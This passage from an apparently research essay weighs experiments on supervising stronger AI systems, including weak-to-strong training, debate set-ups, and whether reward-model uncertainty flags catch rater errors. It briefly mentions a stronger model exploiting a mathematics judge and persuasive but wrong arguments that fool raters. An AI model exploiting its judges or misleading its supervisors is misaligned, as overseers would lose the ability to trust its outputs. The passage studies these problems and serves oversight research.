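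Preliminary results on language tasks were more encouraging. Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 rank questions by difficulty, trained models on the easiest 30% or 50%, and found that the models did well on harder ones. But the rankings were noisy, and GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as difficult even though the extra context can make them easier for a small model. Neither experiment's reported results include how certain the models were on the hard cases, which a developer who had tested uncertainty on easy cases would need to know.

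The effect of this selection on the flags is harder to predict than the others. Dropping questions on which careful people disagree makes the flags look better, because it removes cases where a reward model would be uncertain for reasons other than rater error. Checkable answers are also the most likely to appear in pretraining data, which has the same effect. But the QuALITY experiments pair the correct answer with the most tempting wrong one, which produces more shared mistakes than ordinary rating might and so makes the flags look worse.

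Some answers can be checked even when no expert can judge them reliably. A chess engine evaluates positions better than the best players, and a computer can check a formal proof that few people could follow. An experimenter could have strong players choose between two moves, train an ensemble on their choices, and score its uncertainty flags against an engine's evaluations. Cotra excluded games with a built-in signal because she wanted practice on tasks that lack one, but the signal helps when measuring uncertainty. This experiment would test raters at the limit of human skill, though only in a field with exact rules. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be much harder to detect in fields without such rules.

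### The case for using the gaps anyway

In earlier work, people supervised models less capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues present their set-up as removing this difference, one of the main ones between experiments and the real problem of supervising superhuman systems. They do not claim to have reproduced that problem, and they expect later versions to remove more differences. An experimenter can use any pair of models and any task with known answers, and gets results quickly because no human raters are needed. A method that let GPT-3-level supervision direct GPT-4 would also be useful immediately.

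They propose that researchers list the assumptions that could fail in the future, vary them to see whether the results change, avoid methods that depend on them, and revise the set-up as new kinds of models appear. The tests with altered label errors were a start on this, and they gave widely different results for labels of the same accuracy. Defenders of the method can count that as a success, since using it revealed that the results depend on the kind of error.

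The defence also depends on how large a gap supervisors will have to bridge. Burns and colleagues assume that developers need to align only the first models able to automate alignment research, and that these would be moderately superhuman. As an illustration, they suggest a gap of at most four orders of magnitude in effective computation, less than the seven their experiments spanned. They also assume that progress will be gradual enough for such models to help with the next ones. If either assumption fails, the experiments cover the wrong range. Computation is also an imperfect measure of the gap, because people could check the work of both the smallest and largest GPT-4-family models.

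Researchers who run these experiments raise many of the doubts themselves. Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and solver have similar designs and training data, and that the gap between people and a superhuman system may involve different kinds of failure. They reply that, more realistically, each generation of models may judge the next, so a weaker model would be the actual rater and not a stand-in. This supports the experiments with weak labelers more than those with people. If they are right, the exploitation of the mathematics judge is also a direct forecast of what developers would face. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* acknowledges that no current experiment fully reproduces the target situation, and that its own questions are hard because of their subject matter and do not require long chains of reasoning.

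Leakage, openly missing information and fixed answers all tend to make it easier for reward-model uncertainty to catch rater errors in these experiments. If uncertainty missed the errors despite that help, it would be hard to argue that it would catch them with a superhuman system. Success would be weaker evidence, because the help might explain it. Failure can also mislead when the experimenter has given every rater the same false belief or chosen especially tempting wrong answers. Using raters who differ from one another can reduce that risk.

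Burns and colleagues list several problems for future work, including whether anyone can reliably estimate a strong model's errors at test time without labels.
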